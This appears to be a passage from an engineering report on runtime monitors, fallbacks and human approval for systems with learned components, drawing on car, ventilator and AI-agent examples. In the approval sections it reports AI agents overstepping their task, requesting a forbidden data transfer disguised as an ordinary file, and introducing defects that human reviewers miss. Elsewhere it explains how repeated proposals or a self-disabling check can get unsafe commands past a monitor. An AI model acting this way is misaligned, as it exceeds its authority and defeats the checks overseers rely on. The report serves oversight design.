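The safety argument assumes, among other things, that obstacles do not move towards the car, sensors do not fail and the lane detector is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. This is true, but their formula shows that using the lane detector in the monitor makes some accidents more likely. Suppose both learned detectors fail. Suppose also that the lane error alone causes an accident 10 per cent of the time, an uncorrected obstacle error causes one 90 per cent of the time, and the lane error stops the monitor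 from correcting the obstacle error half the time. The chance of an accident is then 91 per cent without a monitor, 10 per cent with the older monitor and about 50 per cent with the newer one.

How much this matters depends on how often the detectors fail together. Under the rule, two detectors are independent if neither uses the other's output, but in the experiment both were part of one large network and used the same camera and LiDAR. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface could cause errors in both. An engineer adopting the design would need evidence about these joint failures, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

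### When the safety case still depends on the learned controller

Simplex is appealing partly because engineers should be able to retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026), a theoretical paper still in draft, argues that this is true only under conditions that some current designs do not meet.

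The trouble starts when the learned component may try again after a rejection, as many planners based on language models do. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe commands. If the component proposes ten unsafe commands and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With 50 proposals, the chance that an unsafe command gets past the monitor is 92 per cent. This can happen even if the component is not trying to defeat the monitor. Retrying makes no difference if the errors are perfectly correlated, but an engineer who has certified the test only for single commands doesn't know whether they are.

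Wan and colleagues prove that the monitor has to control instead the probability that the set of commands it would accept contains any unsafe one. A braking monitor can do this by calculating the highest acceleration that still leaves room to stop and rejecting everything above it. If the measured distance is right, no proposal above that limit will get through, however many the planner makes. The second attempt that Bansal and colleagues allow their planner is harmless for the same reason, provided their check never accepts an unsafe route.

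The learned component must also have no way to reach the brakes or valves except through the check, and it must not be able to relax the check. A rule that skipped the check whenever the network's confidence score was high would let the network disable it, and a badly trained network might produce high scores all the time.

If the check itself is a fixed calculation, Wan and colleagues show that

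P(accident) ≤ Γ + η

for any learned component, even one designed to cause harm. Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range that the monitor considers possible, and η is the remaining risk in the analysis of the verified controller and its surroundings.

Engineers can easily underestimate Γ. If a monitor uses 13 measurements with independent errors, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being within its stated range, the chance that all 13 are within range is only 51 per cent. Small risks also add up over time. A monitor that decides 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so a one-in-a-billion chance of error per decision allows up to 7 × 10⁻⁵ errors an hour.

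Without such a bound, the accident rate still depends on how often the learned controller gives unsafe commands, so engineers have to measure that frequency again after each retraining.

### What a monitor cannot observe

Sometimes the sensors do not contain enough information to separate a safe situation from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues express the consequence as

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the largest permitted chance of accepting an unsafe command in the dangerous situation, and β is the chance of rejecting the same command in the safe situation. The value δ measures how much the sensor readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap.

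Suppose that fog makes the readings from an empty road similar to those from a road with a stopped car, so that δ is 0.1. If the monitor may allow acceleration in at most 1 per cent of cases when the stopped car is there, it must refuse it in at least 89 per cent of cases when the road is empty. Improving the software cannot avoid this as long as the readings stay the same.

Designers can add a sensor that distinguishes the two situations, such as a radar, or exclude the dangerous one in advance, for instance by running the car on a fenced track. Otherwise, the monitor has to restrict the car to commands that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly, or hand over to the verified controller. The handover helps only if the verified controller is also safe in both situations, and one that stops the car may not be.

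### False alarms and repeated switching

Even with good sensors, monitors sometimes take over unnecessarily. At 72,000 decisions an hour, a false-alarm chance of one in 10,000 per decision would produce about seven false alarms an hour. A car that braked needlessly that often would probably annoy its passengers and endanger the driver behind, and the operator would be tempted to disconnect the monitor.

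A common remedy is to wait until several readings agree. This slows the monitor, and in the braking example, waiting an extra tenth of a second adds about 3 m to the switching distance. Jäger and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when estimating how sharply the path curved. Using only a few points on the path gave a noisy estimate and caused false alarms, while using many smoothed out the noise but could hide a sharp bend. They chose the smoother estimate for the real robot, which still switched unnecessarily once, when its navigation software redrew the path.

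*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes a statistical method for limiting false alarms over a whole period of operation. It applies to barrier functions, including those represented by neural networks. The monitor accumulates evidence that the margin of safety is shrinking faster than the barrier function allows, and raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. If the barrier function is valid, the chance of any alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the period lasts. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet this condition too, so engineers also have to check how quickly the proposed monitor detects a real problem.

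Repeated switching is another problem. If the same threshold is used to switch in both directions, the verified controller may bring the system just inside it, the learned controller may push it out again, and control may pass back and forth many times a second. This wears out valves and motors, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. They avoided repeated switching with their pendulum by using the two thresholds of 1 and 0.1. A wider gap between the thresholds prevents more switching but keeps the learned controller out of use for longer.

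Jäger and colleagues returned control to the learned controller only when the robot was well inside a region where the verified controller was certain to settle. During a recovery, their monitor could switch to another verified controller only if that controller had a shorter guaranteed recovery time, which limited the number of switches. Adding an extra gap between the thresholds had no consistent effect on their robot, perhaps because the recoverable set was already much larger than the region in which they returned control.

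Separate thresholds do not help if the learned controller has a lasting fault, because it will cause another emergency each time it gets control back. If this happens once a minute and the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, the accident rate is 0.006 an hour, or about one a week. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the learned controller disconnected after a set number of interventions until someone finds the cause. On the rover, a person had to acknowledge every emergency stop before the neural network could drive again.

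## Reaching a safe state when the learned component fails

A fallback is what a system does when its monitor or operator switches off or overrules the learned component. To design one, engineers first ask what happens if the machine stops. Nesti and colleagues' rover had an easy fallback, because it could stop anywhere in its corridor without endangering anyone. Stopping a metal press is also usually harmless. Stopping a car is fairly safe at the kerb but not in a motorway lane, and stopping a ventilator can kill the patient within minutes.

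### Machines that can stop at once

Suppose a learned controller decides when a press closes. Engineers usually build such a machine so that it needs both power and a regular signal from the controller to keep moving. An electromagnet holds the brake off against a spring, and a relay cuts the magnet's current unless a pulse arrives from the controller every 50 milliseconds. If the controller crashes, a cable breaks or the building loses power, the spring applies the brake. A reactor's control rods work on the same principle.

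The brake still takes time to work. If the press needs 0.2 seconds to stop and a hand moves at 1.6 metres a second, the light barrier has to be at least 0.32 metres from the closing tools. The press also needs a way to open without completing its stroke, in case it stops with a hand inside.

The pulse check detects only a controller that has stopped sending pulses. A controller that wrongly classifies the press as clear will still send them on time, so the light barrier has to be able to stop the press without the controller. Because a false alarm causes only a small loss of production, engineers can make both the pulse check and the light barrier very sensitive.

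### Vehicles that must find somewhere to stop

A car needs a more elaborate fallback, called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as a manoeuvre that minimises risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 5 seconds and 50 metres to stop, and one travelling at 30 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres.

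The ISO (2024) standard for these manoeuvres distinguishes a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the shoulder. A straight stop in the lane needs little more than working brakes. To reach the shoulder, the car also needs steering, a view of the traffic beside and behind it, and enough power to keep driving until there is a gap. The fault that makes the car stop may therefore also prevent it from reaching the safer place. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of stopping conditions matched to different kinds of damage. A car that has lost one camera might still drive to a parking space, while one that has lost all its sensors might have to brake where it is.

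The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can attain from the condition people should expect it to attain. The first depends on the abilities of the automated driving system, while the second depends only on the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings. For example, if a car with good brakes and steering stops in a tunnel because its software cannot plan a route to the exit, it has reached the condition it can attain, but people should expect it to leave the tunnel before stopping.

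### Machines that must keep running

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can, and switching off a faulty component can leave the aircraft in a dangerous state, as the cutout switches did on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Engineers therefore provide a simpler backup that can continue the essential part of the job.

If a learned controller adjusts a ventilator based on the patient's blood oxygen, the backup might deliver 15 identical breaths a minute. The backup needs its own timer and battery and should take over within one breath, or about four seconds. It should use settings that a clinician entered, because the learned controller's latest settings may be the reason for switching.

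A backup of this kind has to work for much longer than an emergency stop takes. If a backup fails at random once in 10,000 hours and an aircraft is three hours from an airport, the chance that the backup fails before landing is about one in 3,300. For a car that needs the same equipment for ten seconds, the chance is about one in 3.6 million. The aircraft's designers can add another backup, or the operator can choose a route closer to airports. Both figures hold only if the backup was working when the emergency began, so someone has to test it regularly.

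### What engineers have to specify

The requirement "the system will fail safely" is too vague to test, as is "keep the vessel safe". The table gives examples of what a testable specification might contain. The car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed and assessed it for, such as certain streets in dry weather.

| | Press | Driverless car | Ventilator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
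| Trigger | No pulse for 50 milliseconds, or an interrupted light barrier | A serious fault, a collision, or an exit from the operational design domain | No valid command in time for the next breath |
| Time allowed | 0.2 seconds | 5 seconds for a stop in the lane, up to a minute for the shoulder | One breath |
| Resources | Spring and brake | Brakes, steering, sensors and power that survive the fault | Motor, pressure sensor, battery and air supply |
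| Test | Cut the power at the start of each shift | Disable sensors, and feed them false data, on a test track | Disconnect the learned controller before each new patient |
| Who may restart the learned component | The operator, after checking the tools | A person who has checked the car and its surroundings | The clinician at the bedside |

Listing the resources takes particular care, because people tend to include equipment and forget information. To pull over safely, a car needs correct information about its location, its surroundings and the reason it has to stop. If any of it is wrong, the fallback can injure someone even when all the equipment works.

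### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi belonged to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped after detecting her, then pulled over with her pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (6 m) and injured her severely, but she survived.

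Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause. Koopman (2024) notes that Exponent's report is redacted. The report finds that the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors, concerning where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi itself was. The taxi classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

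Exponent was working for Cruise, but Cruise's own recall notice describes a similar fault. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise told it in November 2023 that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the collision detection software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

Pulling over is sensible after many side impacts because it clears the lane. It was the wrong manoeuvre here because the taxi's information about the crash was wrong. The ISO standard would not have prevented this error, since it does not cover methods for detecting when a manoeuvre is needed. The same collision that triggers the fallback can also damage the sensors or put a person where they cannot detect her.

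A rough calculation shows how safe pulling over must be before a car should do it after a collision. Suppose another vehicle hits a stationary taxi in a city lane once in every 1,000 such stops, and dragging a trapped person is ten times as bad as that second crash. Pulling over is then better than staying put only if it drags someone less than once in 10,000 times. By the test-time formula, showing this takes about 30,000 pull-overs after collisions without a dragging, far more than any developer could reasonably collect on the road. On a motorway, where a second crash might follow one stop in 20, the threshold is one in 200 and about 600 such pull-overs would be enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a car on a city street should stay still after a collision until someone has checked around and under it, though the balance may be different on a motorway.

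### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A safe fallback for one car can still cause trouble when a whole fleet uses it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of the intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

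Waymo explained the stoppage in a statement on 23 December. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before crossing. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But there were more requests than Waymo could handle, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

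Such a system can become overloaded very suddenly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. Suppose each car normally asks for help once every five hours, and a member of staff takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet then makes 200 requests an hour, which would keep fewer than two people busy, so a staff of ten is more than enough. Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask again after each ten minutes of driving. Ten people can answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40, which means about 800 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment.

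The staffing would have been adequate if the cars had needed help independently, but the power cut caused them all to need it at once. Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have delayed the requests further, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Axios also points out that hundreds of stationary taxis could block the emergency services after an earthquake or during a large fire.

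During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves. This suggests that at least some of the cars could have reached a better place than where they stopped, and so had fallen short of what the Stanford centre calls the expected condition.

SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025) reports that Waymo then updated its software to help cars recognise large power cuts, act more decisively and pull over without overwhelming the remote staff. The update probably reduces the queue for remote staff, but if cars cross more junctions without confirmation, it also removes a check. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff used to refuse a crossing or correct the car, which Waymo should be able to check in its records.

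Another remedy is a fallback that works without a reply. For example, a car that has waited 30 seconds at the edge of a junction could look for a parking space without crossing. Engineers can also calculate how many units one event could affect and size the shared resources accordingly. If a power cut makes a hundred pressure vessels vent into the same flare, the flare has to be able to burn all the gas at once, even if every vent works properly.

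### What the rules for automated driving require

The EU's 2022 rules, which the Commission has since amended, require a vehicle to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre after an accident, when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain, and when a failure prevents it from driving itself. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It must warn its passengers and other road users, and record when the manoeuvre starts and when the vehicle reaches the safe condition. Passengers must also be able to request the manoeuvre.

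After a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may move off only once an operator, the system's own self-checks or both confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. The rules therefore allow a system to clear itself for restart. After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but the rules do not specifically require a check for someone underneath. A general duty to give the highest priority to protecting human life would cover that case, but engineers cannot test a duty that broad.

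Global rules followed on 24 June 2026, when the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same requirements under two agreements. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the 1958 agreement allows vehicles produced in one participating country to be sold in the others without further controls, but the 1998 agreement, under which the United States, Canada and China voted for the rules, has no such mutual recognition. Countries in the 1998 agreement still have to decide how much of the rules to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

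The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. UN News (2026) had expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that they would take effect in January 2027.

The UN rules set out when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or where it stops, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft guidance. The drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on. Their examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

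This leaves a gap in failure reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, notes that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. A taxi that stopped in the middle of a junction could therefore count as a successful fallback. Working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that the drafters removed provisions on the chosen stopping place from the guidance in July 2026. They left the question of stops that may have contributed to a collision for a second phase.

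Proposals from that phase are due by January 2029. Canada wants the rules to require the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. A British paper from October 2026 raises possible requirements for vehicles when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The guidance will be voluntary and may include chapters on behaviour after a crash, remote assistance and dealing with emergency services.

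## What human supervision and approval can be relied on to do

Waymo's remote staff became a bottleneck during the San Francisco power cut because its cars sometimes needed a person's confirmation before crossing a junction. Designers often add a person when they cannot verify a learned component, but how much protection that person provides depends on the task they are given.

### Three roles

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the system and intervene, or take over after it fails. Engineers call the first arrangement a human in the loop. The table shows what each role would require on the pressure vessel.

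| | Approving each action | Watching and intervening | Taking over after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | An engineer confirms every rise in the pressure setting | An operator watches the learned controller and can switch it off | An operator runs the vessel by hand after the controller crashes |
| Time | Long enough to check the request | Long enough to notice a problem and act before the pressure gets too high | Long enough to understand the situation and regain control |
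| Independent information | A record of earlier changes that the controller cannot edit | A separate pressure gauge and alarm | Gauges that still work after the failure |
| Skill | Judging what the change will lead to | Knowing how the vessel normally behaves | Running the vessel by hand when something is wrong |
| Freedom to refuse | Refusing does not count against the engineer | The operator can stop the vessel without asking a manager | The operator can shut down instead of continuing |

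The roles also differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If an approver doesn't respond, the vessel loses some production. If a supervisor doesn't intervene, the controller continues with any mistake it is making, and if the operator who should take over doesn't, nobody is in control.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why operators find it hard to monitor an automated plant and take over from it. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave them the tasks that designers cannot automate. Those are the hardest tasks, and the operators must do them without the routine work that used to give them practice.

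Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like an inexperienced operator, and will probably have to take over when the plant needs unusual handling.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, and someone who has to act within a minute doesn't have time to build one. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

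Monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the vessel's cooling coil slowly clogged, for example, the controller might keep turning down the heater, and the temperature would look normal until the heater was completely off.

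Bainbridge suggests that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't prepare them for specific faults that nobody has thought of. She concludes that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. She argues mainly from industrial experience, but later experiments with drivers support much of what she says.

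### Taking over a car

Some cars drive themselves until they reach the limits of what they can handle, then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on this handover. One of them, a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, found that the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. A car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time to take over.

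Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, used a simulator to measure how long drivers take to resume control. Their 26 participants needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal (2017). The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. The drivers had little reason to hurry because nothing dangerous was happening, but those occupied with another task were slower and less consistent. Giving everyone much more time would not fully solve the problem, because Liang and colleagues found that takeovers get worse when the warning comes far too early, and drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm.

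A safe takeover also depends on more than speed. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. All 21 trusted the automation highly, and a camera checking whether they were watching the road would not have detected a problem.

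### Automation bias

People can defer to a machine even when they have plenty of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much wrong suggestions can affect human reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were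 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures do not predict how often readers would follow a real product's errors.

Training people about AI does not remove automation bias. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received correct recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 per cent.

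AI advice can still improve decisions overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer and citations from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

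The citations made the physicians worse at catching the model's mistakes. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a tool can raise average accuracy while making its users worse at catching its errors. A safety case needs evidence of how well users catch those errors, but most product evaluations would report average accuracy.

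People reviewing an AI agent's work may miss its errors without knowing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign of failure. When they missed these defects, they were often still highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks that could not reveal the defects.

### How approval load affects safety

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 requests a day, one of which is harmful, and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The reviewer then misses one harmful request every ten days on average. If the reviewer also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the harmless requests, they make about four wrong refusals a day and roughly one correct one. Colleagues will soon complain about the refusals, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to approve more requests.

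The plant could instead send only 20 requests a day to the reviewer and let the rest go ahead. With ten times as long for each, the reviewer might catch 98 per cent of the harmful ones. But some harmful requests may now skip review. If h is the number of harmful requests a day, s the share that skip review and c the share of the others that the reviewer catches, then

misses per day = h × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

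| Requests reviewed a day | Harmful requests that skip review | Reviewer catches | One miss every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | None | 90% | 10 days |
| 200 | None | 50% | 2 days |
| 20 | None | 98% | 50 days |
| 20 | 5% | 98% | 14 days |
| 20 | 10% | 98% | 8 days |

Reducing the reviewer's load helps in this example only if fewer than about 8 per cent of harmful requests skip review. The safest requests to exempt are those that engineers can show to be harmless or easy to undo, regardless of why the learned component made them. The reviewer can then spend their time on actions that are irreversible or could hurt someone.

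A catch rate of 90 per cent may be far too optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. Each tester received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. At 13.6 per cent, the reviewer in the example would miss the harmful request on about six days out of seven.

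Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automated replacement for manual approval, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. But other evidence supports the finding that people stop reading such requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

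Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Another group saw only ten actions, including all seven that overreached, because a model screened them first, and this group blocked 53.9 per cent. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and some approvals were probably not mistakes. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, which many travellers would welcome.

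The content of an approval request may matter as much as its frequency. Anthropic's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a single command but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes. This suggests that people use their judgement more when they can see where the work is going. It does not prove that they catch more dangers, because they may reject many plans as a matter of taste.

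### Ways to strengthen approval

A two-person rule, best known from the handling of nuclear weapons, requires two people to approve an action before it can happen. If each person misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 per cent, which in the example means that one gets through every 100 days. If the second person misses half of what the first misses, one gets through every 20 days. Two reviewers who look at the same screen are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and a reviewer who sees a colleague's signature may assume the colleague checked.

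A second check can overlap with the first, as it did in Anthropic's test. The automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review would have increased the share of commands caught by less than one percentage point. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

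A more independent opinion may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. One group saw ChatGPT's recommendations together with its general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. The trial did not separate the effect of the accuracy information from that of the ratings, and the ratings came from software rather than another person.

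The evidence for independent data is more direct. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests from an AI agent through one of four interfaces. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor an ordinary-looking file that it had built from raw invoice data.

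| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

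The log contained recorded events rather than the agent's own account of them. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from assembling those facts could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Reviewing 200 requests a day at 33 seconds each would take almost two hours, which is another reason to choose approval points carefully. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, so reviewers who see only one harmful request a day would probably do worse.

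Making people wait before they can approve an action, for example by keeping the approve button inactive for a minute, has weaker support. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that research has produced mixed results on whether time pressure increases automation bias. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the assembled consequences decided faster than those with the log and did at least as well, so extra time alone does not explain good decisions. Delaying the action itself has a clearer benefit. If a deletion takes effect only after 24 hours, someone else has a day to notice and cancel it, provided they receive a notice they are likely to read.

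Managers can also add harmless test cases to the queue to measure how many dangerous requests reviewers catch. By the same reasoning as the test-time formula, a reviewer who catches about 30 test cases in a row has shown a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing 99 per cent takes about 300. The tests have to resemble real harmful requests, and reviewers should not be able to tell which requests are tests. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which requests were tests should reduce this loss of trust.

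### When a person should not count as a safety layer

An engineer who assumes a person will catch nine out of ten dangerous events is claiming a risk reduction factor of ten. The drivers on the test track crashed 28 per cent of the time, which would support a factor of only 3.6. The results from Anthropic's testers would support a factor of 1.16, where 1 means no protection. Neither group was doing a plant operator's job, but the results show why a claim of ten needs evidence from the people and the task in question.

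Where a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, a safety assessment should not count on people to respond. Bainbridge writes that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS wrongly assumed that pilots would respond at once.

People also add little protection if all their information comes from the component they are checking, if they never practise, or if they cannot refuse without suffering for it. An officer who approves targets that a weapon system proposes may face all of these problems in combat.

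An engineer could reasonably count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard for the pressure vessel if the alarm has its own sensor and the operator has ten minutes to act, practises the shutdown regularly and can order it alone. If the same operator clicks "approve" 200 times a day on the learned controller's own display, the engineer should not count those approvals as a safeguard until test cases show how many dangerous commands the operator catches.

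## Letting a learned component perform a safety function: the evidence required

A car that must brake for pedestrians has no equivalent of the pressure vessel's trip. A conventional LiDAR check works only at short range and causes unnecessary stops. Beyond that range, the designer must either use a learned detector or rely on the driver alone.

### The case for admission

Leaving out the learned detector also carries a risk. Suppose the drivers of a fleet face 1,000 emergencies involving pedestrians each year and fail to brake in time in 100 of them. A learned braking system that catches 80 of those 100 has a PFD of 0.2, twice the maximum allowed for SIL 1. An engineer following IEC 61508 could not claim any SIL for it, even though the fleet would hit 80 more people a year without it.

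The benefit depends on the drivers behaving as they did before. If they trusted the system so much that they failed in 500 emergencies instead of 100, the system would miss 100 of those 500, and the fleet would be no safer than without it. Unnecessary braking would also add some rear-end collisions. Designers can measure these effects, but those who exclude the detector on principle never do.

Aviation has similar tasks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not.

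However, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as considering "black box" systems unsuitable for such applications. Supporters of allowing them can rightly reply that, as long as conditions stay the same, a pedestrian is better off with a detector nobody can explain than with one that fails more often. But when conditions change, engineers who cannot explain the detector have little basis for predicting its new failure rate.

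The case for admitting a learned component also depends on how bad the alternative is. The pressure vessel's conventional trip is cheap and fails once in 150 calls, so a learned trip would have to outperform a good device for little gain. A learned component that replaces a tired or drunk driver has a much weaker alternative to beat.

### The record of Waymo's driverless fleet

The best evidence that a system built on learned perception can outperform people comes from driverless taxis. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

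| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

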